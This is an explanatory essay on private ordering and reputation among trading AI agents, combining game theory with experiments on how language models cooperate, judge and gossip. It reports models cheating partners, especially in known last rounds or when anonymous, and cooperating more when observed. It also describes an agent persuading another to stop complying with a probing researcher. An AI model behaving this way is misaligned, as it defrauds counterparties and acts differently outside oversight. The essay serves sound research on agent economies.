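# Private ordering and reputation among AI agents without state enforcement

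## Trade without courts and the place of AI agents in it

In private ordering, traders or the community they trade in make, apply and enforce their own rules instead of leaving this to a state. It has become a practical question for AI agents, software systems that run on an AI model and act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. These agents now buy from and hire one another, often for a few cents.

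Suppose a company's agent is preparing a market report and needs an analysis of a large set of shipping prices. It finds another agent that offers to do the job for eight cents and pays in advance from a wallet of digital dollars. The analysis may arrive as promised, arrive full of invented numbers, or never arrive.

The buyer may have a claim for breach of contract, but nobody sues over eight cents, an ordinary price in this trade. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a finding by the blockchain analysts Chainalysis that more than 87% of the payments they studied were for less than ten cents. The buyer also may not know whom to sue. Every agent has an operator, the person or firm that runs it, can change or replace it, and takes its gains and losses. Public registries let operators declare which agents are theirs, but *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an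 analysis for the blockchain-intelligence company TRM Labs, notes that this is voluntary and that most participants don't do it. Even if the buyer identifies the operator, it may be based in a different country and rent its computers in a third, so the buyer has to establish which court can hear the case and which country's law applies before the court considers the missing analysis.

Speed makes the problem worse because autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which often rules out human oversight in real time (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Virtual Agent Economies*). By the time somebody at the buyer's firm notices the loss, the seller's agent could have taken eight cents each from ten thousand other buyers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that monitoring and enforcement, two of the standard ways to keep a human agent in line,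 may fail against software that works at this speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

The buyer also cannot sue the agent itself, because it has no legal personality. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, considers two ways to assign legal responsibility for what agents do. The first is to require every agent that enters a contract to be registered to a person or firm that answers for all its acts. But few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" can lead an agent to do many things its user did not foresee. The second is to let an agent sue and be sued in its own name, as the law came to allow for corporations. That helps a cheated buyer only if the agent also holds assets that a court can seize. Hadfield and Koh wrote in December 2025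 that the identity and registration systems agents will need did not yet exist.

### Private ordering and its neighbours

Under state law, a legislature or court makes the rules, a judge applies them, and an officer can seize the loser's property. Under private ordering, the rules come from custom or a code the traders wrote, and are applied by other traders or by judges the traders choose. No officer can seize property, and the main penalties are a bad reputation and other traders' refusal to deal.

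Relational contracts are a weaker arrangement than private ordering. They are informal agreements between firms that expect to deal with each other again. Hadfield and Koh explain that no court could formally enforce these agreements, but the value of the future relationship gives each side an incentive to keep them. If a seller cheats a buyer in such a relationship, it loses only that buyer. In a community with private ordering, a shared rule determines whether the seller committed a breach, and the seller can also lose the business of people it has never met.

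A platform owner's rules differ from private ordering because the owner writes them rather than the traders, although the state writes neither. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and it can do so because it owns the site. An ordinary trader can only decline to deal. The distinction is less clear when a platform hosts a reputation system, because the traders supply the judgements but the owner decides how to display them and can shut the system down.

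Most private ordering takes place where law is still available. A trader who ignores the community's verdict usually knows that a lawsuit could follow. This also holds for AI agents, because their operators are people and firms, and a victim with a large enough loss can try to find and sue them. Private ordering may depend on law more than it seems to. Hadfield and Koh argue that even credit rating agencies, which look like a purely private source of reputation, could not function without legally defined identity and registration. They also say that private records, and clubs that could exclude members, played a significant part in the commercial revolution, before the regulatory state emerged. But medieval traders still had some law. Trade with no state backing at all is therefore a harder test than most of the historical examples, and the eight-cent purchase from an unknown operator comes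 close to it.

### What an AI agent consists of

A language model produces text on request. Kolt describes an agent as a system that takes a goal such as "conduct market research", draws up a plan, and uses outside tools to carry it out. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent as a language model joined to a conventional program that keeps the model running over time and on task.

An agent's model supplies its reasoning and language. Its instructions, usually a block of text that the other side never sees, specify whom it acts for and what it should try to get. Memory holds whatever the agent keeps from earlier dealings; without it, the agent cannot recognise a seller that cheated it yesterday. Tools let the agent act on the world, and the most important one for trade is the wallet. Grigera Naón describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer puts digital dollars into the wallet and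 the agent spends them as it works, without asking a person to approve each purchase. The operator stands outside the software and can change any of these parts.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic gives an idea of how much the prices agents get depend on their model and their instructions. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees let agents running on the company's Claude models trade their real belongings over the office messaging system for one week in December 2025. Each agent's instructions came from a short interview with the employee, and the agents then traded without human approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, Anthropic gave each participant an even chance of having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38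 when Haiku did. Across all items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect once the researchers allowed for higher asking prices. Participants with the weaker model did not notice that they had done worse.

So an operator who swaps the model may substantially change how an agent trades, while its name and customers stay the same. The experiment is less informative about honesty, because the agents had almost no opportunity to cheat on a deal. The participants were colleagues, Anthropic had promised them that the exchanges would go ahead, and they handed over the goods in person.

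### Why cheating wins a single round

In the prepaid bargain only the buyer can be cheated, but in many bargains both sides can. Suppose the seller can send junk in place of the analysis, and the buyer, having promised to keep the analysis private, can resell it. Each side has to choose before it knows what the other has done. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. In one example, each side gains 2 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 3 and the victim gets 0.

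| Gain to the side choosing the row | Other side is honest | Other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 2 | 0 |
| Cheat | 3 | 1 |

A trader facing an honest partner gets 3 by cheating and 2 by being honest. If the partner cheats, the trader gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. Cheating is better by one unit in either case, so a trader who cares only about this round does not need to guess what the other will do. Both traders reason this way and cheat, so each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had been honest. Promising beforehand to be honest does not change this result if there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

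The prepaid version works no better. The seller moves last and gets 3 from cheating but only 2 from honoring the deal. A buyer's agent that can foresee this expects 0 from paying, so it has reason to keep its money. If it does, even an honest seller loses the sale.

The table's numbers are gains to operators, and an AI agent may not pursue its operator's gains faithfully. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what their systems are optimising, so a real agent could be more or less honest than the table predicts. They also point out that software agents, unlike humans, might read each other's source code. Game theorists have shown that mutual honesty can then be an equilibrium even in a single round. For instance, a program could deal honestly with an exact copy of itself and cheat everyone else, which leaves its partner nothing to gain by running different code. This requires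 each side to see the code the other is really running, but the buyer in the eight-cent bargain sees only a web address and a price.

### What people expect, and what trade exists

Proponents think agents will make bargains of this kind much cheaper to strike and police. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a coming era in which faithful agents negotiate and verify on people's behalf at little cost. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, haggling, checking identities and enforcing contracts. They are less sure that markets will work better as a result. They note that easier job applications have already left many firms with several times as many applicants as before.

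Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, are warier. They call a set of linked markets in which agents deal with one another a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by whether someone designed them or they arose on their own, and by how easily events inside them spill over into the human economy. On the present course, they think, a vast agent economy will arise by accident and spill over very easily. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. They put considerable weight on reputation as a remedy, provided that a good reputation is worth more to an agent over time than the immediate gain from deceit. In the table, that gain is the extra unit that a lone cheat collects.

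Hadfield and Koh make fewer predictions because they think the evidence on how AI agents behave is still too thin. They ask instead which institutions such an economy would need. Their answer bears on the optimists' case because enforcement can be cheap only if someone can identify the agent and the operator to enforce against.

Actual trade between agents is growing from a very small base. The main channel is x402, a payment protocol that the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests a resource from a server, the server returns a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary then checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, but no step in the process tests the goods.

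Grigera Naón reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. The typical wallet now makes its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025. These figures reveal little about how many payers are agents, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge tried to separate agents from scripts, starting with about 198.9 million settlements across three blockchains since May 2025, worth roughly $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each. After removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, Hodge was left with $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over more than a year. The lower figure counts only payers that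 kept up a varied pattern of small payments for months and had either joined the public registry ERC-8004 or paid more than one seller. Hodge concedes that the range may be too low, because an agent that repeatedly buys the same service would look like a script. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total for x402 of about $15.0 million, with a further $25,000 on a newer rival protocol in its first weeks after March 2026.

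Larger companies are building for much more than this. Mastercard launched a service for payments between agents in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that in October Mastercard's head of product called the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point". On 30 June the crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace in which agents find, hire and pay one another and build lasting reputations. Its marketing chief told the press that such commerce could be worth a trillion dollars within five years (Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*). That is a vendor's forecast, while Hodge estimates that agents were moving $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026.

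### What private ordering needs

Private ordering can enforce the eight-cent bargain in place of a court only if the seller's operator has future business worth protecting. Stealing one payment gains the operator little, but the profit on one honest job is even smaller, so its incentive to be honest depends heavily on how many jobs are still to come. The traders who would have supplied those jobs must also learn of the theft before they pay.

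Those traders also have to be willing to exclude the seller, even though it never harmed them and may be offering the lowest price. They also need agreed rules and somebody who can decide whether it is a breach if the analysis arrives an hour late or with one wrong row in ten thousand. Otherwise, traders will shun some honest sellers and keep dealing with some who cheat.

All of this depends on lasting identity, because a bad record deters an operator only if it stays attached to that operator. An operator can replace the model, rewrite the instructions, or abandon the wallet and come back under another name. Ramesh notes that people can deploy an agent on OKX's marketplace without registering a standard account.

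## Reputation: when a record of past conduct makes honesty pay

A trader's reputation is what others believe about it based on its past conduct, and they use it to decide how to deal with the trader. Game theorists can calculate how much future business a trader must stand to lose for honesty to be more profitable than cheating. In their simplest case, two traders deal only with each other and keep the same names.

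### Two traders who keep meeting

The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each side gets 2 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, and a side that cheats while the other is honest gets 3. The two sides now trade round after round with no fixed end. Each stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round.

A gain in the next round is worth less than the same gain today, because it comes later and because there may be no next round. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for both by giving the present value of one unit of gain in the next round. If an operator values next week's dollar at 99 cents today and sees a 60% chance that the buyer will return next week, δ is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59.

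A trader that stays honest gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) today. A trader that cheats now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. An agent that cheats gains one unit now and loses one unit in every later round. At δ = 1/2, the discounted losses add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which equals the gain.

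The threat to retaliate forever is credible here, because cheating is also the best reply to a partner that will cheat from now on.

Thin profit margins raise the threshold for δ. Suppose the seller in the eight-cent bargain spends seven cents producing the analysis. An honest job earns it one cent, while a worthless file earns it eight cents once and loses the buyer for good. Honesty pays only if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, so δ must be at least 7/8. If the analysis cost four cents to produce, a δ of 1/2 would be enough.

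### A known last round

These calculations assume that nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose both traders know there will be ten. In the tenth round, neither has future business to lose, so both cheat. In the ninth, both know that the other will cheat in the tenth whatever happens now, so honesty earns nothing later and both cheat again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both cheat from the start.

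Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that when self-interested agents play a known number of rounds, cheating in every round is the only stable outcome, even if every agent can see all past conduct. An unknown end weakens cooperation much less, because δ already includes the chance that play stops.

Language models do not all follow this logic. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. When the partner had been generous, GPT-5.2 always cheated in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the experimenters had described the partner as cooperative, but was less consistent if they had described it as competitive. Cooperation with generous partners still averaged 91% over the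 whole game, so it did not collapse from the first round. However, the scripted partners were not able to take the approaching last round into account, and cooperation might be lower between two models that can. The researchers warn that a trader who knows which model runs the other side's agent could time its own cheating accordingly.

### Strangers and a shared record

Many agents will trade with each other only once, so a cheater need not fear retaliation from its victim. Theorists study this situation with the donation game, in which a donor decides each round whether to help a recipient. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, where b is larger than c. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, players meet at random, no pair ever meets twice, and whoever was a donor in one round is a recipient in the next. A donor can therefore hope for repayment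 only from third parties. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others, without expecting repayment from the same party.

If only the donor and recipient see what happened, a self-interested donor never helps. But suppose everyone sees everything, and all donors help recipients with a clean record and refuse the rest. A donor who helps loses c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth δb today. A donor who refuses keeps c, but the next donor refuses to help it. Helping is therefore worthwhile if δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b. The same choice comes up every second round, so considering later rounds does not change this condition. With c = 1 and b = 5, δ must be at least 1/5.

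The prisoner's dilemma above gives the same result. Its payoffs are those of two players who each start with 1 and simultaneously decide whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 2. This makes c/b equal to 1/2, the same threshold found for two repeat traders. If everyone in a community can see all past conduct, that knowledge can therefore keep strangers honest, as a victim's memory does for two repeat traders.

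In real communities, donors do not always know a recipient's record. The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied this case in 1998, letting q be the probability that a donor knows the record. They showed that helping only those with a good enough record holds up against cheats if qb > c, as Vallinder and Hughes (2024) report in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. The condition is easy to derive if donors also help recipients whose records they do not know. A trader that always helps those in good standing gains b and loses c. A trader that never helps loses nothing, and still gains b whenever the donor does not know its record, which happens with probability 1 − q. The helper does better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to qb > c. With c = 1 and b = 5, donors must know the record more than one-fifth of the time.

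The less often an agent's record is known, the more it must value the future for helping to be worthwhile. If roles alternate and donors trust anyone whose record they do not know, helping is worthwhile when δ × q is at least c/b. When c/b is 0.2, a trader whose record is always known needs a δ of at least 0.2, and one whose record is known half the time needs at least 0.4. Vallinder and Hughes note that q tends to be lower in large populations and thin networks. A worldwide market where each agent buys from only a few sellers has both features.

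### The trader who refuses a known cheat

The rule "help anyone with a clean record" doesn't define a clean record. Suppose Ann's agent has cheated someone, and Bob's agent, which has never cheated, refuses to help it. A cheat would also refuse to help, so the community has to decide whether the refusal counts against Bob's agent.

Under image scoring, the simplest rule, helping improves a trader's record and refusing worsens it, whoever the recipient is, so refusing to help a cheat damages the refuser's own record. With c = 1 and b = 5, Bob's agent can give up 1 to help the cheat and keep a good record that brings it 5 next time, or it can save 1 and lose the 5. It does better to help, and so does every other trader that meets the cheat, so nobody carries out the punishment that the scheme depends on.

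This leads to second-order free riding. Some traders may stop checking records and help everyone, leaving others to refuse cheats. As long as nobody cheats, they earn as much as traders who check. When a cheat appears, or an honest trader fails by accident, they earn more under image scoring, because they never refuse anyone and so never get a bad mark. As they spread, fewer traders refuse cheats, until cheating is profitable again. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits later theorists, among them Leimar and Hammerstein, with showing that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once traders sometimes fail to help by mistake.

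The remedy is to judge an act by the recipient's standing. Under all the common rules, helping a trader in good standing is good and refusing one is bad, but the rules differ on how to judge acts towards recipients in bad standing. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) simulated four of these rules in a population of 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategy was earning most. Help was worth five times what the donor gave up, and actions and judgements each went wrong 1% of the time. The table shows how often donors helped and what Bob's agent would earn from each choice, counting the next donor's help and ignoring discounting and error.

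| Rule | Mark for helping a cheat | Mark for refusing a cheat | Bob's gain if he helps | Bob's gain if he refuses | Help given in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 4 | 0 | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 4 | 5 | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | −1 | 5 | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | −1 | 0 | 24% |

Under simple standing, Bob does better by refusing, since he saves 1 and keeps his good reputation. Stern judging gives second-order free riders a bad mark, which probably explains why it did best. Shunning did worst because a trader that meets a cheat gets a bad mark whatever it does, so bad marks spread through the population.

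Simple standing and stern judging belong to a family that the theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found by searching systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable despite errors. Eight rules passed, now called the "leading eight". Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that they share:

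- Good traders help good traders, and keep their good name by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses a good trader gets a bad name.
- A good trader may refuse a bad one without losing its good name.
- A trader with a bad name can restore it by helping a good one.

The eight rules differ only in how they mark a trader in three cases: a good trader helps a bad one, a bad trader helps another bad one, or a bad trader refuses to help another bad one. The mark in each case can be good or bad, which makes eight combinations.

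Glynatsi and colleagues also calculate how much error such rules can tolerate. Under simple standing or stern judging, a good reputation is worth b, the value of the help it brings next time. If a fraction μ of marks are wrong, helping a good trader raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ, so helping is worthwhile if (1 − 2μ)b > c, where c is what the helper gives up. With b = 5 and c = 1, traders have an incentive to help until 40% of marks are wrong, though they would be refusing many honest partners long before then. The result assumes that everyone sees the same mark.

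Theorists have not settled on the best way to mark people who refuse to help cheats. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed leaving the refuser's record unchanged, a rule they call "staying". Glynatsi and colleagues count it among the leading eight. Evidence is also mixed on whether people accept justified refusals as justified. For a marketplace of agents, the choice of rule affects what its records must contain. A published completion rate is a form of image scoring, because an agent that turns down a known cheat's order looks the same as one that abandons an honest customer. The record must include the customer's standing at the time to distinguish the two.

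Even the best of these rules does not guarantee honest trade. If all donors ignore records, a good record brings nothing, so no donor has a reason to help. Zhu and colleagues point out that universal cheating therefore remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that when agents interact in groups, a population that always cheats is stable under every rule for judging conduct. The theory shows that reputation can sustain cooperation among strangers, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given population of agents ends up honest.

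### Language models playing with records

The best-known early experiment is by Vallinder and Hughes, from December 2024. Twelve agents running on the same model each began with 10 units and played 12 rounds of a donation game, in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, and none knew how many rounds there would be. A donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what its partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The donor could therefore judge whether a stingy act had been a fair response to a stingy partner.

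After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. The researchers ran all ten generations five times for each of three models. If every agent had always given everything, average holdings would have reached 30,720 units.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew more generous on average over the generations. Generosity among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents rose only weakly and sometimes crashed, and GPT-4o agents became slightly less generous in all five runs. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group has to start above some threshold of generosity. That would fit a game with both an honest and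 a cheating equilibrium, but five runs are limited evidence.

The experimenters also let donors pay to destroy twice as much of a recipient's wealth. Claude agents ended richer with this option than without it, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters, so the threat alone may have been enough. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended much poorer.

Cooperation also depended on the length of the record. When donors saw only the recipient's last act, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents. That fits the theory, since donors who see one act without its context can use only image scoring. But agents could also learn more from the longer record about how generous the group was in general, and the models in *CoopEval (2026)* cooperated slightly less when they had such higher-order information.

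Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a finite number of rounds, but this has limited force here because agents who do not know the number cannot reason backward from the last round. Vallinder and Hughes themselves raise a more serious problem, which is that Claude may simply write more generous strategies each time it is asked for a new one, whichever agents survived. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market (2026)* notes that the original design cannot rule this out, and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment for that reason. The three models from 2024 are now out of date, so the lasting result is that identical rules and records led to very different societies depending on the model.

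Newer models respond to a partner's reputation, but more to how the partner plays. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the three models from 2025 and 2026 cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with partners described as competitive. They cooperated 91% of the time with partners that followed a generous script and 18% with partners that followed an exploitative one. A false reputation would therefore help a cheat less in a long relationship than in a single sale, where the buyer has no other evidence. The descriptions supposedly came from a questionnaire, and models might give more weight to a record of completed trades.

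*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how five small open models behave in a single meeting with a partner. Each model received the partner's public score, from −5 to +5, and a short history consistent with that score. The three models that write out their reasoning before answering cooperated with high-scoring partners 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones. The gap was 37 points for the two ordinary chat models.

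Jung and colleagues also tested whether models protect their own reputations. They told a model either that future partners would see its choice or that the choice was anonymous. Visibility raised cooperation by about 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the chat models. A purely self-interested trader would never cooperate in a single anonymous round, so the models' honesty came mostly from something other than concern for their record. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes cheated partners with a perfect score more often than partners one point below it, which suggests that they will occasionally use anonymity to exploit a partner that looks very trusting.

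Part of the weakness is that some models calculate the payoff for only one round. In 30-round games with payoffs of 3 for mutual honesty, 1 for mutual cheating and 5 for a lone cheat, the model Qwen3-8B often reasoned that if its partner is honest with probability p, honesty brings 3p and cheating brings 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more. This is correct for one round but leaves out the other 29. When Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions reminding the model that the best choice in a single round may not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones rose from 53 to 80 points. The same reminder did not help a chat model. Even if an operator's δ is high enough to make honesty the better choice, it affects the agent's conduct only if the agent takes the future into account.

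### Language models as judges of conduct

A market of agents also needs someone to rate conduct for the record, and language models are obvious candidates because they can read a dispute in seconds. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person helps or refuses another, and asked whether the first person now deserved a good or a bad reputation. The stories varied the names, the kind of help and the recipient's prior standing.

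Every model except the small Llama 2 7B broadly rated helping a good person as good and refusing one as bad. Their ratings differed when the recipient was bad. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, and in most families the newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Nearly all the models also rated people differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, which would be a serious fault in a judge of commercial disputes.

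Wei and colleagues extended the question to groups. In their game, three players each decide whether to pay 1 into a common pool, which then grows by some factor and is shared equally. The researchers checked all 262,144 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting. When cooperation was barely profitable, at most 128 combinations kept it stable. All 128 share a principle the researchers call "all good, help; one bad, halt". A good player contributes if both partners are in good standing, and holds back if exactly one is not.

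Withholding help because of one cheat also hurts an honest partner, but waiting for a second cheat would let the first one profit. In a mostly honest population, a new cheat nearly always finds itself among honest players. However, severity can also leave a population stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. This can happen under 12 of the 128 combinations, because players with bad reputations find too few good partners to help restore them.

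Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of each possible act in this game, 50 times per case. Given only the facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back almost regardless of the partners' standing, which is close to image scoring. Two further prompts were tried, one summarising the leading eight and the other explaining that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Both made the models more likely to approve of holding back when both partners were bad. When exactly one partner was bad, the case that determines whether a first cheat profits, the models still approved of holding back in only a minority of runs. Wei and colleagues conclude that such models are "overly forgiving" as judges. This leniency towards cheats also makes them harsh on honest traders who refuse to deal with cheats.

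The test used only two models from 2025 and an abstract game, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would judge a late delivery of data. Instructions can also change these judgements, though not always in the intended direction. When Pires and colleagues told the models they tested that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, the rule under which refusing to help a cheat harms your own reputation.

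The ranking in the table above holds when everyone shares one opinion of each trader. Pires and colleagues also simulated populations in which each player keeps its own opinions. One player may then refuse a trader it considers a cheat, while an onlooker who thinks well of that trader marks the refusal as an offence. Under Llama 3.3 70B's nearly stern rule, cooperation fell from the highest of the models compared to almost nothing. It stayed moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, because observers who look only at the act have less to disagree about. A strict rule therefore needs a record that all traders share, and agents that keep separate records may do better with a lenient rule.

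## Gossip: how news of conduct spreads without a central record

Most of the theory above assumes that all traders see the same record. Without one, traders can still learn about a cheat through gossip, meaning reports about a trader's conduct from those who dealt with it or saw what it did. If the eight-cent analysis turns out to be full of invented numbers, the buyer's agent can warn other buyers' agents.

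Gossip is less reliable than direct observation because the listener depends on what the speaker noticed and chose to tell. It also differs from a central rating, in which one keeper combines reports into a single score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a rating platform called Cairn. Agents look up the community's opinion of a data source or tool before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterwards. Cairn combines these ratings, giving old ones less weight. With gossip, each listener decides which reports to believe, so no keeper can rig the score, but nobody can withdraw a false report for everyone at once. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) raises the same problem for computer networks, where "gossip" means that each machine passes data to a few others, which pass it on in turn.

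Gossip can support honest trade by raising q, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record, and by bringing traders' opinions closer together. Agreement matters because strict rules for judging conduct fail when each trader keeps its own opinions. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites a theoretical result that no cooperative norm is stable if people's opinions of each other are statistically independent, as well as work by Kawakatsu and colleagues on how much gossip a population needs to reach enough agreement.

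### Why report, and why report truthfully

A warning will not recover the eight cents the cheated buyer lost. It helps other buyers, some of which may be the cheated buyer's competitors. If the warning costs even a tenth of a cent in computing, a purely self-interested buyer stays silent and leaves the reporting to others.

Language-model agents sometimes warn each other about someone's conduct without being asked. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents, Doug and Mira, whom a researcher separately asked to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that the researcher was using the same pattern of requests on both of them to probe their file systems, and Mira agreed to stop complying. The two agents had the same owner, so neither had a reason to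 leave the other exposed, and agents of competing firms might be less helpful.

A report may also be false. A seller can falsely accuse a competitor of cheating to win its customers, and two dishonest sellers can praise each other. Listeners who know this may ignore all gossip, including honest reports.

### When gossip can support cooperation

The most detailed test so far is ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), by Zhu and colleagues. They use the donation game from the previous section, in which a donor gives up c so that a recipient gains b, roles alternate, and no pair meets twice. Without gossip or a public record, the only equilibrium is for donors always to refuse, even if the game goes on forever.

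Suppose that each recipient broadcasts a truthful message about the donor, and that donors help anyone who has not been reported for refusing. Helping is then worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least c/b, the same threshold as with a fully public record. A donor who always helps gets a total payoff of (δb − c)/(1 − δ²), while one who refuses gets nothing from then on. With c = 1 and b = 5, the payoff from always helping is about 198 at δ = 0.99, 2 at δ = 0.5, and −0.5 at δ = 0.1.

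In the proof, recipients have only a weak reason to be truthful. A recipient's message affects the donor's future but not the recipient's own, so the recipient neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. If reporting left it even slightly worse off, or lying left it even slightly better off, it would choose differently. Zhu and colleagues also note that cooperation collapses if recipients lie.

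The strategy in the proof also has the weakness of image scoring. If a donor refuses to help a known cheat, the cheat can truthfully report the refusal, and the donor then loses all later help. The proof does not cover this case. Simple standing would solve the problem, since the community can see who sent each message.

### What the ALIGN agents did

In the main experiment, nine agents played 36 rounds with c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.99. Each agent met every other agent once, acting as donor in four meetings and as recipient in the other four. After the donor chose, the recipient picked a tone (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a public message of up to 150 words. Every agent could read all earlier messages.

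Zhu and colleagues tested eight models with five random seeds each. They told the agents that the game would go on indefinitely, although it stopped after 36 rounds. In three other versions, they removed the gossip, announced the last round, or lowered δ to 0.1. Theory predicts that self-interested agents will not cooperate in any of these. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
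|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models. The mid-range figures are imprecise because those for Gemini and Qwen have standard errors of more than 20 percentage points. The size of the effect also depended on the game. When both partners chose at once, as in the prisoner's dilemma, gossip still led DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner to cooperate every time, but LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time and Gemini 23%.

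Zhu and colleagues class the first four models in the table as reasoning models and the other four as chat models. The reasoning models mostly cooperated only when it benefited them. At δ = 0.99, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner explained that refusing would save it 1 now but lose it 5 each time it was a recipient later. At δ = 0.1, it judged that the future loss was worth less than the immediate gain, and refused. The chat model GPT-4o Mini helped almost every time there was gossip, even when the game was about to end. Some chat models also refused when helping would have benefited them. Gemini sometimes refused at δ = 0.99 because it would never meet the same partner again, overlooking what third parties would read about it.

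The division is not clean. Kimi cooperated about half the time at δ = 0.1, where helping loses money. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the fairest comparison because the researchers ran the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. Both versions refused to help without gossip and with a known last round, and both usually helped with gossip at δ = 0.99. They differed most at δ = 0.1, where the chat version helped 27% of the time.

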